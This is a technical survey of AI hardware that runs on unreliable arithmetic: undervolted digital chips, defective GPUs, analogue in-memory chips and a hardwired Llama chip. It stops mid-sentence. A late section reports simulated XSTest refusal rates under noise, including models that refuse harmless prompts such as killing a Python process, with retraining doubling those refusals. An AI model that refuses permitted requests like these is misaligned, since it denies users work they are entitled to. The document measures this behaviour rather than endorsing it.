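On a chip that runs below its safe voltage, checksums constantly detect errors. Repeating every affected multiplication at normal voltage would use up much of the energy saved, so three recent designs avoid repeating them all. *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) repeats a calculation only when the errors are likely to matter. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) replaces impossibly large results with zero. Maras and colleagues keep the network's sums so small that they never need the unreliable bits.

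| | *ReaLM* | *CREATE* | Maras and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chip | 14 nm, 256 × 256 multipliers | 22 nm, arrays of 128 × 128 multipliers | 2 nm, 32 × 32 multipliers |
| Normal voltage | 0.9 V | 0.9 V | 0.7 V |
| Reduced voltage | 0.65 to 0.83 V | Adjustable down to 0.6 V | 0.5 V |
| Errors | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Tasks | Text prediction, common-sense questions | Minecraft, robot control | Image recognition, text prediction |
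| Energy saving | 2% to 36%, depending on the layer | 41% of computing energy | 39% |
| Compared with | Earlier protection methods | The same chip at 0.9 V | The same chip at 0.7 V |

*ReaLM* starts from an odd result. Most layers tolerate a few huge errors and also many tiny ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors does serious harm. Huge errors do little damage there because the chip converts each result back to 8 bits, which cuts off anything out of range. *ReaLM* therefore counts only the checksum mismatches larger than a threshold θ, and repeats the multiplication if there are too many of them. The threshold falls as the total mismatch D grows:

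log₂ θ = b − (a − 1) log₂ D

The team inserted errors into language models and fitted a (which is above 1) and b to the results. The extra circuits increase area by 1.4% and power use by 1.8%.

Running one type of layer in OPT-1.3B, a small language model, at 0.72 volts without protection raised perplexity by 18.54. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The protection method in *ReaLM* limited the increase to 0.29 and used 23% less energy than earlier methods.

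The savings depend heavily on the layer. The largest, 35.83%, is for the layer that computes the "values" in OPT-1.3B's attention step. *ReaLM* saved only 2% to 3% in the layers that produce the final output of the attention and feed-forward steps. These layers feed a normalisation step, which rescales a whole list of activations by its overall size, so one wrong number can damage the entire list. For example, the list 1, −1, 1, −1 has a root mean square of 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. If an error turns one entry into 100, the root mean square rises to about 50, and the other three entries shrink to about a fiftieth of their proper size.

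The sensitive layers hold about a third of the weights in the transformer blocks of LLaMA-3-8B, the larger model in the test. Averaging the savings across layers, in proportion to each layer's number of weights, gives a total of roughly 11%. *ReaLM* measured the savings one layer type at a time and allowed each type a small loss of quality, so the losses could add up if every layer ran at low voltage. It also leaves out text generation for a single user, which usually runs on other circuits and uses most of its energy to fetch weights.

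In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the instructions of a real A100 while it ran six small language models. Normalisation was the most robust of the four components they compared. This result and the seemingly contrary one in *ReaLM* can both be true, because *ReaLM* corrupted the numbers that go into the normalisation step, while Chai, Liu and colleagues counted faults that hit the step itself. The most vulnerable component was the last layer, which produces the logits, perhaps because no later layer can dampen its errors.

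The same experiments produced failures that the simulations for low-voltage chips leave out. A single flipped bit led to a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. Many of these runs crashed because the flip corrupted a memory address. *ReaLM* and *CREATE* insert errors only into the results of matrix multiplications, so they assume that the rest of the chip works perfectly. The size of an error also depends on the number format. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point number turned 0.2 into about 7 × 10³⁷, an error too large for 8-bit integers to produce.

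### A robot's task success at low voltage

*CREATE* tests JARVIS-1, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft with two networks. The planner, a language model with about 8 billion weights, breaks a task such as making a stone pickaxe into steps. The controller, with 61 million weights, chooses each action based on the screen. Without protection, the agent's success rate fell sharply when the planner's bit error rate reached about 2 in 100 million. The controller tolerated rates up to about 1 in 10,000, which is 5,000 times higher.

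Normalisation explains part of this difference, because the planner has extreme activations that make it more sensitive. Another reason is that the planner runs once for many actions, so a nonsensical plan sends the agent the wrong way for a long time. The controller runs at every step and can often correct a bad move with the next one. Its tolerance for errors depends on what the agent is doing. A wrong step hardly matters while the agent looks for trees, but a single error can interrupt the precise series of blows needed to chop one down.

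The *CREATE* design has three defences:

- A circuit at the edge of each array sets any result outside the valid range to zero. With 1 error in 100,000 bits in the planner, this raised success at making a wooden pickaxe from 0% to 85%.
- A Hadamard rotation, like the one some developers use for four-bit numbers, spreads out the planner's extreme activations.
- A small extra network predicts how important the controller's next action is, and the chip raises or lowers the voltage to match.

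At 0.75 volts, the unprotected agent almost never succeeded. The first defence restored 71% of its normal success rate on average, and the first two together restored 97%. With all three defences, the chip used 40.6% less energy for computing at the lowest voltages that preserved task success. This figure accounts for any extra energy used when lower voltages made the agent take more steps or fail.

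Xie, Wan and their team estimate an energy saving of 29.5% to 37.3% for the whole chip. The estimate is more convincing for the controller than for the planner. The controller's weights fit into the chip's 71 megabytes of memory, but the planner's take up nearly 8 gigabytes. A planner that writes 25 tokens should have to fetch its weights 25 times, yet the team attributes only about a third of the planner's energy to memory. The team also expects batteries to last 15% to 30% longer, assuming that a robot's computer uses at least as much energy as its motors.

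The rule for lowering the voltage may be risky outside a game. It lowers the voltage when the controller's preferences are spread evenly over the possible actions (high entropy), on the assumption that a step is unimportant if many actions look about equally good. But errors most easily change the action at these steps, because the margins between actions are smallest. In Minecraft, a controller without a clear preference is usually wandering. A robot near people could also be unsure because it faces something unfamiliar, and it would then compute least reliably when a mistake could hurt someone.

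Success rates are also a poor measure of rare accidents. The team ran each experiment at least 100 times, but if a dangerous action never occurred in 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3%.

### Keeping sums out of the unreliable bits

Maras and colleagues inserted the timing errors from their simulated 0.5-volt chip into ResNet-50, an image network. Accuracy fell to 0%, even when only one multiplier unit was faulty. Shortening the inputs from 8 bits to 4 barely changed the error rate, because both sizes use the same 24-bit accumulator.

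Their solution is to switch off the unreliable top bits and make sure that the network never needs them. The number of reliable bits depends on the clock: all 24 at 1 gigahertz, 19 at 1.4, 14 at 1.8 and only 11 at 2 gigahertz. If the inputs have N bits and the accumulator has P reliable bits, no sum can overflow as long as

|w₁| + |w₂| + … ≤ (2^P − 2) / (2^N − 1)

The w's are the integer weights that feed one output, and the rule assumes they average zero. With 14 reliable bits and 8-bit inputs, their magnitudes can total at most 64. With 4-bit inputs, the limit rises to 1,092. The method therefore uses fewer bits per number, prunes weights and, during training, penalizes any output that exceeds its limit. Layers that lose too much accuracy run at a slower clock, which gives them more reliable bits.

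Across two image networks, a vision transformer and a small language model, the chip used 39% less energy than at 0.7 volts. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the 8-bit baseline, and the language model's perplexity stayed within one point. Much of the saving does not depend on this method, because any chip can run safely at 0.5 volts if it halves its clock speed. Compared with that slower but error-free chip, the method saved 12% to 20%. Its main benefit is speed, since the chip was roughly a quarter to a third slower than at 0.7 volts, instead of half as fast.

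This approach has a clear safety advantage over tolerating errors. As long as the bits identified as reliable are always correct, every chip gives the same result, and a developer can test the modified network on an ordinary computer. The evidence that these bits are reliable comes from a simulation of manufacturing variation. Ageing could slow the transistors further and reduce the number of reliable bits over the years.

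### Defective chips in large fleets

Some chips compute wrong results even at their normal voltage. Engineers call this silent data corruption when no alarm goes off. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random flips that engineers used to worry about, but gives no time period. The best rates come from companies that train language models on thousands of chips. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, cite the figures for Meta and Google:

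| Operator | Reported | GPU-hours per incident (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (Lei and colleagues) | 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours | 1.9 million |
| Meta | A hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs, 1.4% of them silent corruption | 3.2 million |
| Google | An incident every one to two weeks in its TPU clusters | Cluster size not given |

At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Lei and colleagues traced their 18 incidents to 13 faulty GPUs, or about 3 faulty GPUs per thousand per year of operation. Both rates are minimums because they exclude errors that went unnoticed.

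Faulty chips can be hard to catch because they work correctly most of the time. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. When they repeated the work that had exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others about once in 100 million attempts. Many failed only with certain operations or ranges of numbers. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues report that Nvidia's diagnostic suite finds about 70% of faulty GPUs, but it takes over eight hours to run. Forty percent of the faults appeared after about a year in use, so the problem isn't limited to new chips.

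These defects look different from the errors in most low-voltage studies. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU. Single flipped bits made up less than 40% of the bit-flip events, although many studies insert only single flips. Only 1% of the corrupted results were infinite or not a number, so software that looks for such values would miss almost all of them.

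One wrong value can spread to every chip in the cluster during training, but during inference it affects only the requests the faulty chip handles. Meta warns that these requests can come from thousands of users before anyone finds the fault, and that such errors can bypass privacy and integrity rules. None of the low-voltage studies tested whether errors make a language model answer requests it should refuse.

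A designer who lowers the voltage on purpose can estimate the error rate, train the network to tolerate the errors and raise the voltage again if they do too much harm. But the voltage margin also protects the chip against ageing, so without it new defects will probably appear sooner. The defences described above would miss some of them, because *ReaLM* deliberately ignores small errors and *CREATE* lets through any result within the normal range. One of ByteDance's defective GPUs typically made errors smaller than 0.001.

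Tolerating errors also makes defective chips harder to find. ByteDance's engineers identify a faulty GPU by running the same work on it and a healthy one, then comparing the results bit by bit. If healthy chips also make errors, their results no longer match each other, so a mismatch doesn't show that a chip is defective.

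## Analogue chips that compute inside memory

An analogue in-memory chip multiplies inside the memory cells that hold the weights, so it never has to fetch them. However, it represents numbers as voltages and currents instead of bits, which causes a small error in almost every result, whereas a digital chip running below its safe voltage makes occasional errors. Researchers have run small networks on analogue in-memory chips, but most results for language models come from simulations.

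### Multiplying with voltages and currents

The memory cells sit in a grid where horizontal and vertical wires cross. Each cell holds a weight as a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance. Currents that flow into the same column wire add up, so the current at the end of column j is

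I_j = V₁G₁ⱼ + V₂G₂ⱼ + …

This is one entry of the product of a vector and a matrix, and the grid computes all the entries at once. In the following example, the chip has tried to set four cells to certain conductances (in microsiemens) and has slightly missed each one:

| | Column 1, intended | Column 1, actual | Column 2, intended | Column 2, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 50 | 53 | 10 | 9 |
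| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 20 | 18 | 40 | 41 |
| Current (microamperes) | 12 | 12.4 | 6 | 5.9 |

The two cells in column 1 are off by 6% and 10%, but in opposite directions, so the current is off by only 3%. A converter then turns each current back into a digital number. If its steps are 0.5 apart, it outputs 12.5 and 6.0, so column 2 happens to be correct. The cells also fluctuate from moment to moment. If the next reading of column 1 is 12.2, the converter outputs 12.0 for the same input.

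Conductance can't be negative, so chips use separate cells for the positive and negative parts of a weight. IBM's HERMES chip, which provides the hardware or the noise data for several experiments below, uses phase-change memory, made from a material whose conductance depends on how much of it is crystalline. The chip has 64 grids of 256 by 256 weights, or 4.2 million weights in total, so a model with 3.8 billion would need about 900 chips.

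### Where the energy goes

An analogue chip saves the energy of fetching weights if they all fit in its cells. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that stacked layers of analogue memory could be up to 1,000 times more energy-efficient than GPUs for some language models.

The converters at the edges of the grid use much of the remaining energy. A grid of 256 by 256 cells does 65,536 multiplications but needs only 256 conversions on the way in and 256 on the way out, so a larger grid uses less conversion energy per multiplication. The power and area of analogue circuits grow exponentially with precision, so IBM's design uses only 8 bits. It runs attention and other steps on 16-bit digital circuits, which also use energy.

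Larger grids have longer wires, and the wires' resistance distorts the currents. *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which going from 32 by 32 cells to 64 by 64 raised the average error from 14% to 26%. Tripling the cells' resistance reduced the error to 7%.

### Sources of error

| Error | Cause | When it changes |
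|---|---|---|
| Programming noise | The chip can't set a cell to exactly the intended conductance | When the chip rewrites the weights |
| Read noise | Random fluctuations in cells and circuits | At every reading |
| Drift | Conductance falls after writing, notably in phase-change memory | Quickly at first, then ever more slowly |
| Converter rounding | Converters have few bits and a fixed range | Never, for the same signal |
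| Wire resistance | Voltage drops along the wires | With the inputs and weights |

On HERMES, programming noise is the largest of these. The chip writes a cell, reads it and corrects it several times, and programming noise is the error that remains. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) gives a formula fitted to the chip. If the largest weight in a column is 1, the typical error of a weight w between 0.292 and 1 is

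σ = 0.012 + 0.245w − 0.54w² + 0.40w³

For a weight of 0.5, σ is about 0.05, or 10% of the weight. Smaller weights follow a similar curve with other constants. A weight of 0.1 has a typical error of 0.03, or 30%.

Drift makes test results go out of date. In *The inherent adversarial robustness of analog in-memory computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2025) simulated drift for a small image network on HERMES. Accuracy fell from 87.1% just after programming to 83.7% a day later and 80.9% after a week.

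Converters have the same trouble with outliers as four-bit number formats, because the largest input sets the range. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) models the error of a 7-bit converter as up to 1/126 of the largest input, so if one activation is 100, every other activation can be off by 0.8. The paper also simulates Llama-3-8B with only the attention weights of its first six blocks on analogue hardware. Adding 7-bit converters and 2% input noise reduced the model's score on factual questions from 46.8% to 24.5%.

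Most of this loss was avoidable. Dividing the large inputs by a constant and multiplying the matching weights by it narrows the range of the inputs without changing the exact product. With this change, and an error-free path for the eight worst inputs to the newly trained weights, the score rose to 43.6%. The simulation assumes the error-free path, which a real chip would have to provide.

*Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews other remedies, such as splitting a number across several cells and adding error-correcting codes. Their overheads reduce the saving.

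### Training language models to tolerate noise

Developers can also prepare the network by adding simulated noise to its weights during training, much as others do with random bit errors for low-voltage chips. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, tested such training on many types of network. But experiments on real chips had covered only networks with fewer than 50 million weights when Büchel and colleagues at IBM applied the method to two language models, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion weights) and Llama-3.2-1B. Their method works as follows:

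1. The original model writes 20 billion tokens of text, less than 1% of the amount used to train it.
2. A copy of the model learns to predict the same next-token probabilities as the original.
3. During this training, the software rounds each layer's inputs and outputs to 8 bits. It also adds random noise to the weights, typically 2% to 3% of the largest weight in each channel.
4. After every update, the software clips the largest weights.

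Clipping helped more than the noise did, and the formula for programming noise shows why. In a column whose largest weight is 1, a weight of 0.1 has a typical error of 0.03. If clipping lowers the largest weight to 0.4, the chip can store the 0.1 weight at a higher conductance, which reduces its typical error to about 0.016.

Training took 96 older GPUs about 230 hours for Phi-3-mini and 90 hours for the Llama model. The team then simulated HERMES's programming noise and ran each test with ten different sets of random errors:

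| Version | Phi-3-mini, nine tests | Phi-3-mini, school mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B, nine tests | Llama-3.2-1B, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit digital | 70.03% | 79.91% | 45.49% | 45.79% |
| Original with analogue noise | 62.02% | 58.48% | 35.68% | 22.59% |
| Retrained, with analogue noise | 66.22% | 71.35% | 40.91% | 30.75% |
| Four-bit digital (LLM-QAT) | 65.70% | 69.90% | 40.24% | 26.99% |
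| Four-bit digital (SpinQuant) | 67.55% | 74.83% | 42.40% | 37.38% |

The retrained models do slightly better than LLM-QAT, which trains a model with four-bit rounding, but worse than SpinQuant, which adjusts the input range for every token. Analogue chips can't make that adjustment efficiently. IBM's claim that its models match four-bit digital ones is therefore fair for digital models with fixed input ranges, but not for the best digital method. Preparing a model for rounding also doesn't prepare it for noise. With analogue noise, SpinQuant's average score for Phi-3-mini fell from 67.55% to 43.68%.

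Retraining also made the results more consistent. Across ten sets of random errors, each representing one programming of the hardware, the standard deviation of Phi-3-mini's mathematics score was 8.1 percentage points for the original model and 1.0 for the retrained one. Without retraining, two chips that hold the same model can therefore differ noticeably in ability.

Methods that need less retraining are catching up. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) rotates the inputs and outputs of each layer instead of retraining. In simulation, this came very close to IBM's result for Phi-3-mini and within 2.7 points of IBM's result for the Llama model. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) trains only a small set of extra weights. This raised an 8-billion-weight Llama model's score on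 a reasoning task from 38% to 71%, still about 15 points behind the digital version. For models made of many specialised subnetworks (experts), *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing* proposes running the most noise-sensitive experts on a digital chip, along with the 5% to 6% of weights that process every token.

Accuracy can fall abruptly as noise increases in a network that wasn't trained to tolerate it. In *ABNAT*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2027) simulated a small image network whose accuracy was 86% at a noise level of 0.05, 64% at 0.10 and 10% at 0.15. Noise-aware training raised accuracy at 0.15 to 72%. But they also found that noise-trained networks can give confident answers even when noise has badly distorted their attention, the step that sets how much each part of the input counts. High confidence is therefore weak evidence that such a network is working properly.

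### Errors that build up token by token

An ordinary language model does not revise the tokens it has written, so if noise changes "water" to "wine", the rest of the reply builds on "wine". Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many rounds, beginning with the tokens they predict with the most confidence. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes them more tolerant of analogue noise.

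The team used a cluster of 16 analogue chips with flash memory. The chips did the multiplications in the attention and feed-forward layers, and digital processors did everything else. The noise level here is the typical error of a weight as a share of its size. The team estimated how much noise each model could tolerate before its quality fell by 2%:

| Size | Ordinary model | Diffusion model | Ratio |
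|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million weights | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| 125 million weights | 0.28 | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| 8 billion weights (Llama-3 and LLaDA) | 0.03 | 0.09 | 3 |

The ratios for the two small pairs are more reliable because the models in each pair had matching sizes and training. Llama-3 and LLaDA had different training, and the team measured their quality by mathematics scores instead of prediction loss. The cluster's own noise level was 0.15, more than either large model could tolerate. At that level, Llama-3's score on school mathematics fell from 74.8% to 51.2%, and LLaDA's from 70.2% to 62.8%.

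Feng, Ye and colleagues also looked for the cause. Drawing new noise in every round didn't help, which suggests that the many rounds weren't simply averaging out the noise. The round in which the model fixed a token mattered more. When they forced the 45-million-weight model to fix a token in the first round, 84% of the comparisons that followed showed a mismatch, compared with 27% when they waited eight rounds.

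This tolerance to noise requires extra energy. Increasing the number of rounds from 64 to 512 reduced the relative drop in LLaDA's score due to noise from 40% to 4%, but raised the energy per reply from 0.41 to 3.15 joules. Feng, Ye and colleagues give no energy figure for Llama-3, so we can't tell whether a diffusion model on noisy chips saves energy overall.

Noise does even more harm if the chip also uses analogue cells to store keys and values, the two lists of numbers a language model keeps for every earlier token. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Selective KV Cache Protection*, simulated noise in these lists for nine models, and average perplexity rose from 11.06 to 33.91. Most of the damage came from noise in the lists for the first few tokens, which attract attention from the whole text, and for the most recent ones. Keeping the lists for the first 8 and the latest 120 tokens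 in digital memory reduced perplexity to 11.95.

### Noise as a defence against attacks

Some researchers argue that analogue noise makes networks safer because it disrupts adversarial attacks, small deliberate changes to an input that cause a wrong answer. Lammie and colleagues made the first test of this on a real chip, HERMES, using a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They tried three attacks:

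- PGD uses the network's gradients to change many pixels slightly.
- Square changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help.
- OnePixel changes very few pixels, but by a lot.

The team counted only attacks on images that the network had classified correctly. All three types of attack succeeded most often against the original 32-bit network, less often after noise-aware training, less still on a simulated digital chip with four-bit weights, and least often on HERMES. Accuracy without an attack fell in the same order, from 88.4% to 87.8%, 86.6% and 84.3%.

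Part of the protection came from the training, since the retrained network resisted attacks better even in exact arithmetic. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) reports a similar effect. A digital chip could run the same retrained weights and get that part of the protection without the noise.

The first comparison also favoured the analogue chip, because the attacks on the other versions were tailored to the exact system under attack, whereas those on HERMES came from a simulation of it. Lammie and colleagues therefore gave the attacker full access to the chip in a second experiment. The attacker recorded the inputs to every layer, estimated the stored weights from 2,000 random multiplications per grid, and calculated gradients on a digital copy. These attacks worked better than those from the simulation, but less well than attacks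 on the digital design.

Roy and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion five years earlier. They simulated three grids of resistive memory and measured accuracy under attack. When the attacker knew the weights but assumed exact digital arithmetic, the noisiest grid raised accuracy by up to 35 percentage points on a ten-class image set, 23 on a 100-class set and 10 on ImageNet. These gains apply to attacks that change each pixel's brightness by at most one step out of 255. Once the changes exceeded two steps, accuracy fell to zero on digital hardware, and the analogue grids no longer helped. The noisiest grid also lowered accuracy without an attack, from 71.4% to 55.5% on the 100-class set.

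Roy and colleagues then let the attacker use analogue hardware to design the attack, and found that this could get around the protection. The attacks worked better when the attacker's grid matched the target more closely. The errors in these simulations were a fixed function of the inputs and conductances, so an attacker with the same grid could reproduce them. HERMES also has random errors, which may explain why some of its protection survived.

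Randomness at each reading may be less important to the defence than it appears. In further simulations by Lammie and colleagues, noise that stayed fixed after programming protected as well as noise that changed at each reading, at the same loss of accuracy. If fixed errors provide much of the protection, the defence depends largely on keeping the attacker from measuring the chip. In the same simulations, noise added to a grid's outputs protected better than noise in the weights.

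An attack designed for one chip may fail on another, because each has its own programming errors. This makes it harder to attack a whole fleet with a single image. But Lammie and colleagues expect this protection to shrink as engineers make analogue chips more accurate.

### Why random errors hinder both attackers and testers

Suppose an attacker finds an image for which a wrong label scores 0.1 higher than the right one, and the chip's random errors typically shift that gap by 0.3. If the errors follow a bell curve, the right label still wins in about 37% of runs, and the attack fails. But the same errors mislabel an ordinary image just as often when its right label leads by the same small margin.

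An attacker may also be able to try again. If the errors differ at each reading, five attempts with this image have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester needs many more runs to rule out rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a single input fails less than once in 1,000 runs, the tester has to run it about 3,000 times without a failure.

Repeated runs on one chip don't show how other chips will behave, because every run shares the same programming errors. To show that fewer than 1% of chips fail on an input, a manufacturer would have to test about 300 chips without finding a failure. Because of drift, the chips would also need further tests as they age.

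### Inputs that fail most often

Testers can save effort if they know which inputs are most at risk. Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026), in *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise*, a paper for the DATE chip-design conference, found a useful predictor. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's answer is, and its gradient shows how the loss responds to a change in each pixel. The curvature measures how fast this gradient g itself changes when the image x changes slightly:

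curvature(x) = average length of g(x + hv) − g(x)

Here v is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, h is 0.001, and the average covers ten patterns.

The team simulated analogue chips with converter rounding, read noise, programming noise and drift. They sorted the images into ten equal groups by curvature, then counted those that a network classified correctly in exact arithmetic but wrongly on the simulated chip:

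| Network and image set | Failures, lowest curvature | Failures, highest curvature |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.14% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.34% | 13.75% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 73.69% | 94.93% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 2.67% | 29.74% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 8.54% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 97.76% | 99.3% |

On the smaller image sets, the networks fail 5 to 24 times as often on the most sharply curved tenth of images as on the flattest tenth. On ImageNet, curvature hardly helps predict failures because the noise breaks the networks almost completely. The simulations used no noise-aware training or other correction, so a chip that used them should fail far less often. But nobody has shown that its failures would still concentrate on the same images.

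High-curvature images often show blurred or partly hidden objects, or familiar objects from unusual angles. Pruned networks also tend to fail on hard images. Average accuracy on clear pictures would therefore understate the risk for, say, a camera that has to spot a half-hidden pedestrian.

Sharma and colleagues suggest sending high-curvature inputs to a digital processor. Their formula isn't practical for this because it requires the correct label, and because calculating gradients for eleven versions of each image takes far more computation than classifying the image digitally. It is better suited to choosing difficult test images in advance. The margin between the top two answers might serve the same purpose with less computation, but Sharma's team didn't compare the two methods.

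### Refusals under analogue noise

Nobody appears to have published a test of refusals, or of any other safety behaviour of a language model, on a physical analogue chip. The closest evidence is a simulation by Büchel and colleagues. They used XSTest, a set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that can look harmful, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" The noise was HERMES's programming noise, again with ten sets of random errors:

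| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 82.0% | 18.4% |
| Original with noise | 73.3% ± 6.7 | 11.4% ± 4.4 |
| Retrained | 81.5% | 16.0% |
| Retrained with noise | 80.7% ± 2.5 | 16.5% ± 3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 77.0% | 8.0% |
| Original with noise | 79.1% ± 8.7 | 11.4% ± 4.1 |
| Retrained | 88.5% | 16.4% |
| Retrained with noise | 87.5% ± 2.4 | 16.7% ± 4.3 |

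Noise made the original Phi-3-mini answer about 17 more of the 200 harmful prompts. With noise, the original Llama model refused slightly more of them on average, but the results varied widely. A chip one standard deviation below the average would refuse only about 70% of the prompts, so a developer who tested a good chip could overestimate the safety of the others.

Noise-aware training narrowed the spread and prevented most of Phi-3-mini's loss. Even without noise, it also raised the Llama model's refusals of harmful prompts from 77% to 88.5% and doubled its refusals of harmless ones. A developer who retrains a model for an analogue chip therefore has to repeat the safety tests, even if the chip is accurate. XSTest consists of plain questions, so these results don't show how a model on a noisy chip would respond to prompts designed to get around refusals.

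## Taalas HC1: a language model fixed in silicon

Analogue chips avoid fetching weights by computing inside the memory that holds them. The Canadian company Taalas does something similar with digital circuits, but makes the weights permanent. Its first chip, HC1, announced in February 2026, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. Nobody can change those weights after manufacture, so an attacker can't overwrite them, but the operator also can't repair the model in the usual way, by retraining it and loading new weights.

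### Weights in the wiring

Chip factories print circuits layer by layer, using patterned plates called masks. A mask ROM, a type of read-only memory, stores data in its wiring, by whether each transistor connects to a wire.

*Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026) explains that wiring can also do arithmetic and presents an open-source tool for turning a model's weights into mask patterns. The tool handles models whose weights are all −1, 0 or +1. A transistor connects to a "plus" wire for +1, to a "minus" wire for −1 and to neither for 0. With inputs of 3, 5 and 2 and weights of +1, −1 and 0, the circuit computes 3 − 5 = −2 without multiplying.

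HC1's weights have more than three possible values, and Taalas hasn't disclosed how the chip multiplies by them. According to Pai, the company's patent filing describes single-transistor memory cells but stops at the circuit that reads them. Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores four bits and does the multiplication, and that the design is "fully digital" (*Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, 2026).

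HC1 measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest chip that a factory can print in one piece, and has 53 billion transistors. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that switching to another model changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers. Taalas can reuse the masks for the other layers, which keeps down the cost of a new version. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes a similar approach for a model with 120 billion weights, spread over several chips that would be identical except for their upper metal layers.

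At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 gigabytes. To generate 17,000 tokens per second for one user, an ordinary chip would have to read all the weights from memory 17,000 times a second, or 272 terabytes per second. At the H100's 11.68 picojoules per bit, the reads alone would take about 25 kilowatts. Storing the weights in 3 bits would reduce this to about 4.8 kilowatts, still far more than HC1 uses. Most of the saving therefore has to come from not moving the weights.

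A language model also needs writable memory while it runs, mainly for its keys and values. HC1 stores these in on-chip SRAM, which also holds adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour. The operator can also change the context length, the amount of text the model can take into account.

The context and the adapters share this space, so enlarging one leaves less room for the other. Llama 3.1 8B stores 65,536 numbers for each token of context. Taalas's public service accepts at most 6,144 tokens, which would fill about 400 megabytes at 8 bits per number. Taalas hasn't said how many bits it uses.

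### Speed and power

Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, reports about 17,000 tokens per second per user, for prompts and replies of roughly 1,000 tokens each. The comparison figures come from several sources:

| System | Tokens per second per user | HC1 is faster by | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | | Taalas |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | 9× | Artificial Analysis |
| SambaNova | 916 | 19× | Artificial Analysis |
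| Groq | 609 | 28× | Artificial Analysis |
| Nvidia B200 | 353 | 48× | Taalas |
| Nvidia H200 | 230 | 74× | Nvidia |

The exact HC1 and B200 figures appear in Notebookcheck, and the others in heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. Journalists who tried the public chatbot saw similar speeds. heise online reached almost 16,000 tokens per second, and the electronics news site CNX Software reports 15,000 to 16,000 for typical questions. The speed is therefore credible, but the table's per-user comparison favors HC1. A GPU can serve many users at once, so its total output is much higher than its speed per user. Taalas hasn't said how many users one HC1 can serve.

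Reports of HC1's power use range from 200 to 2,500 watts because some refer to one card and others to a whole server. Bajic told The Next Platform that a card uses about 200 watts. A server with ten cards and two ordinary processors uses 2,500 watts, so everything except the cards uses about 500 watts.

If one card really generates 17,000 tokens per second at 200 watts, each token takes about 12 millijoules, or 15 including the card's share of the server's power. Serving several users at once could lower these figures. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured 347 to 994 millijoules per token on an Nvidia B300, depending on the number of users. Their model had only 1.7 billion weights but worked with about 16,000 tokens of context, which takes more energy per token than a short chat.

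Taalas also claims that HC1 uses a tenth of the power of existing systems, but the baseline is unclear. Bajic compares HC1 with "the current state of the art", while SiliconANGLE names the H200 and CNX Software names Cerebras.

### What three-bit weights do to the answers

HC1 departs from the reference computation mainly in its number format. Taalas designed the chip before the industry had settled on standard formats for very short numbers, so it used its own 3-bit format for some weights and 6 bits for others. Three bits allow only eight values. Bajic acknowledges "some quality degradations relative to GPU benchmarks" but gives no figures. Kaitchup, a contractor who worked on evaluation and quantisation for Taalas, writes in *Taalas HC1* that the format "clearly impacts model quality".

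The only outside measurement of the loss appears to be by Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who work for Exstill, a company that designs a competing chip. They measured quality in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each actual next token in a text, and B is the length of the text in bytes. Lower values mean better predictions. Taalas's service doesn't reveal its probabilities, so the team had to estimate the result indirectly:

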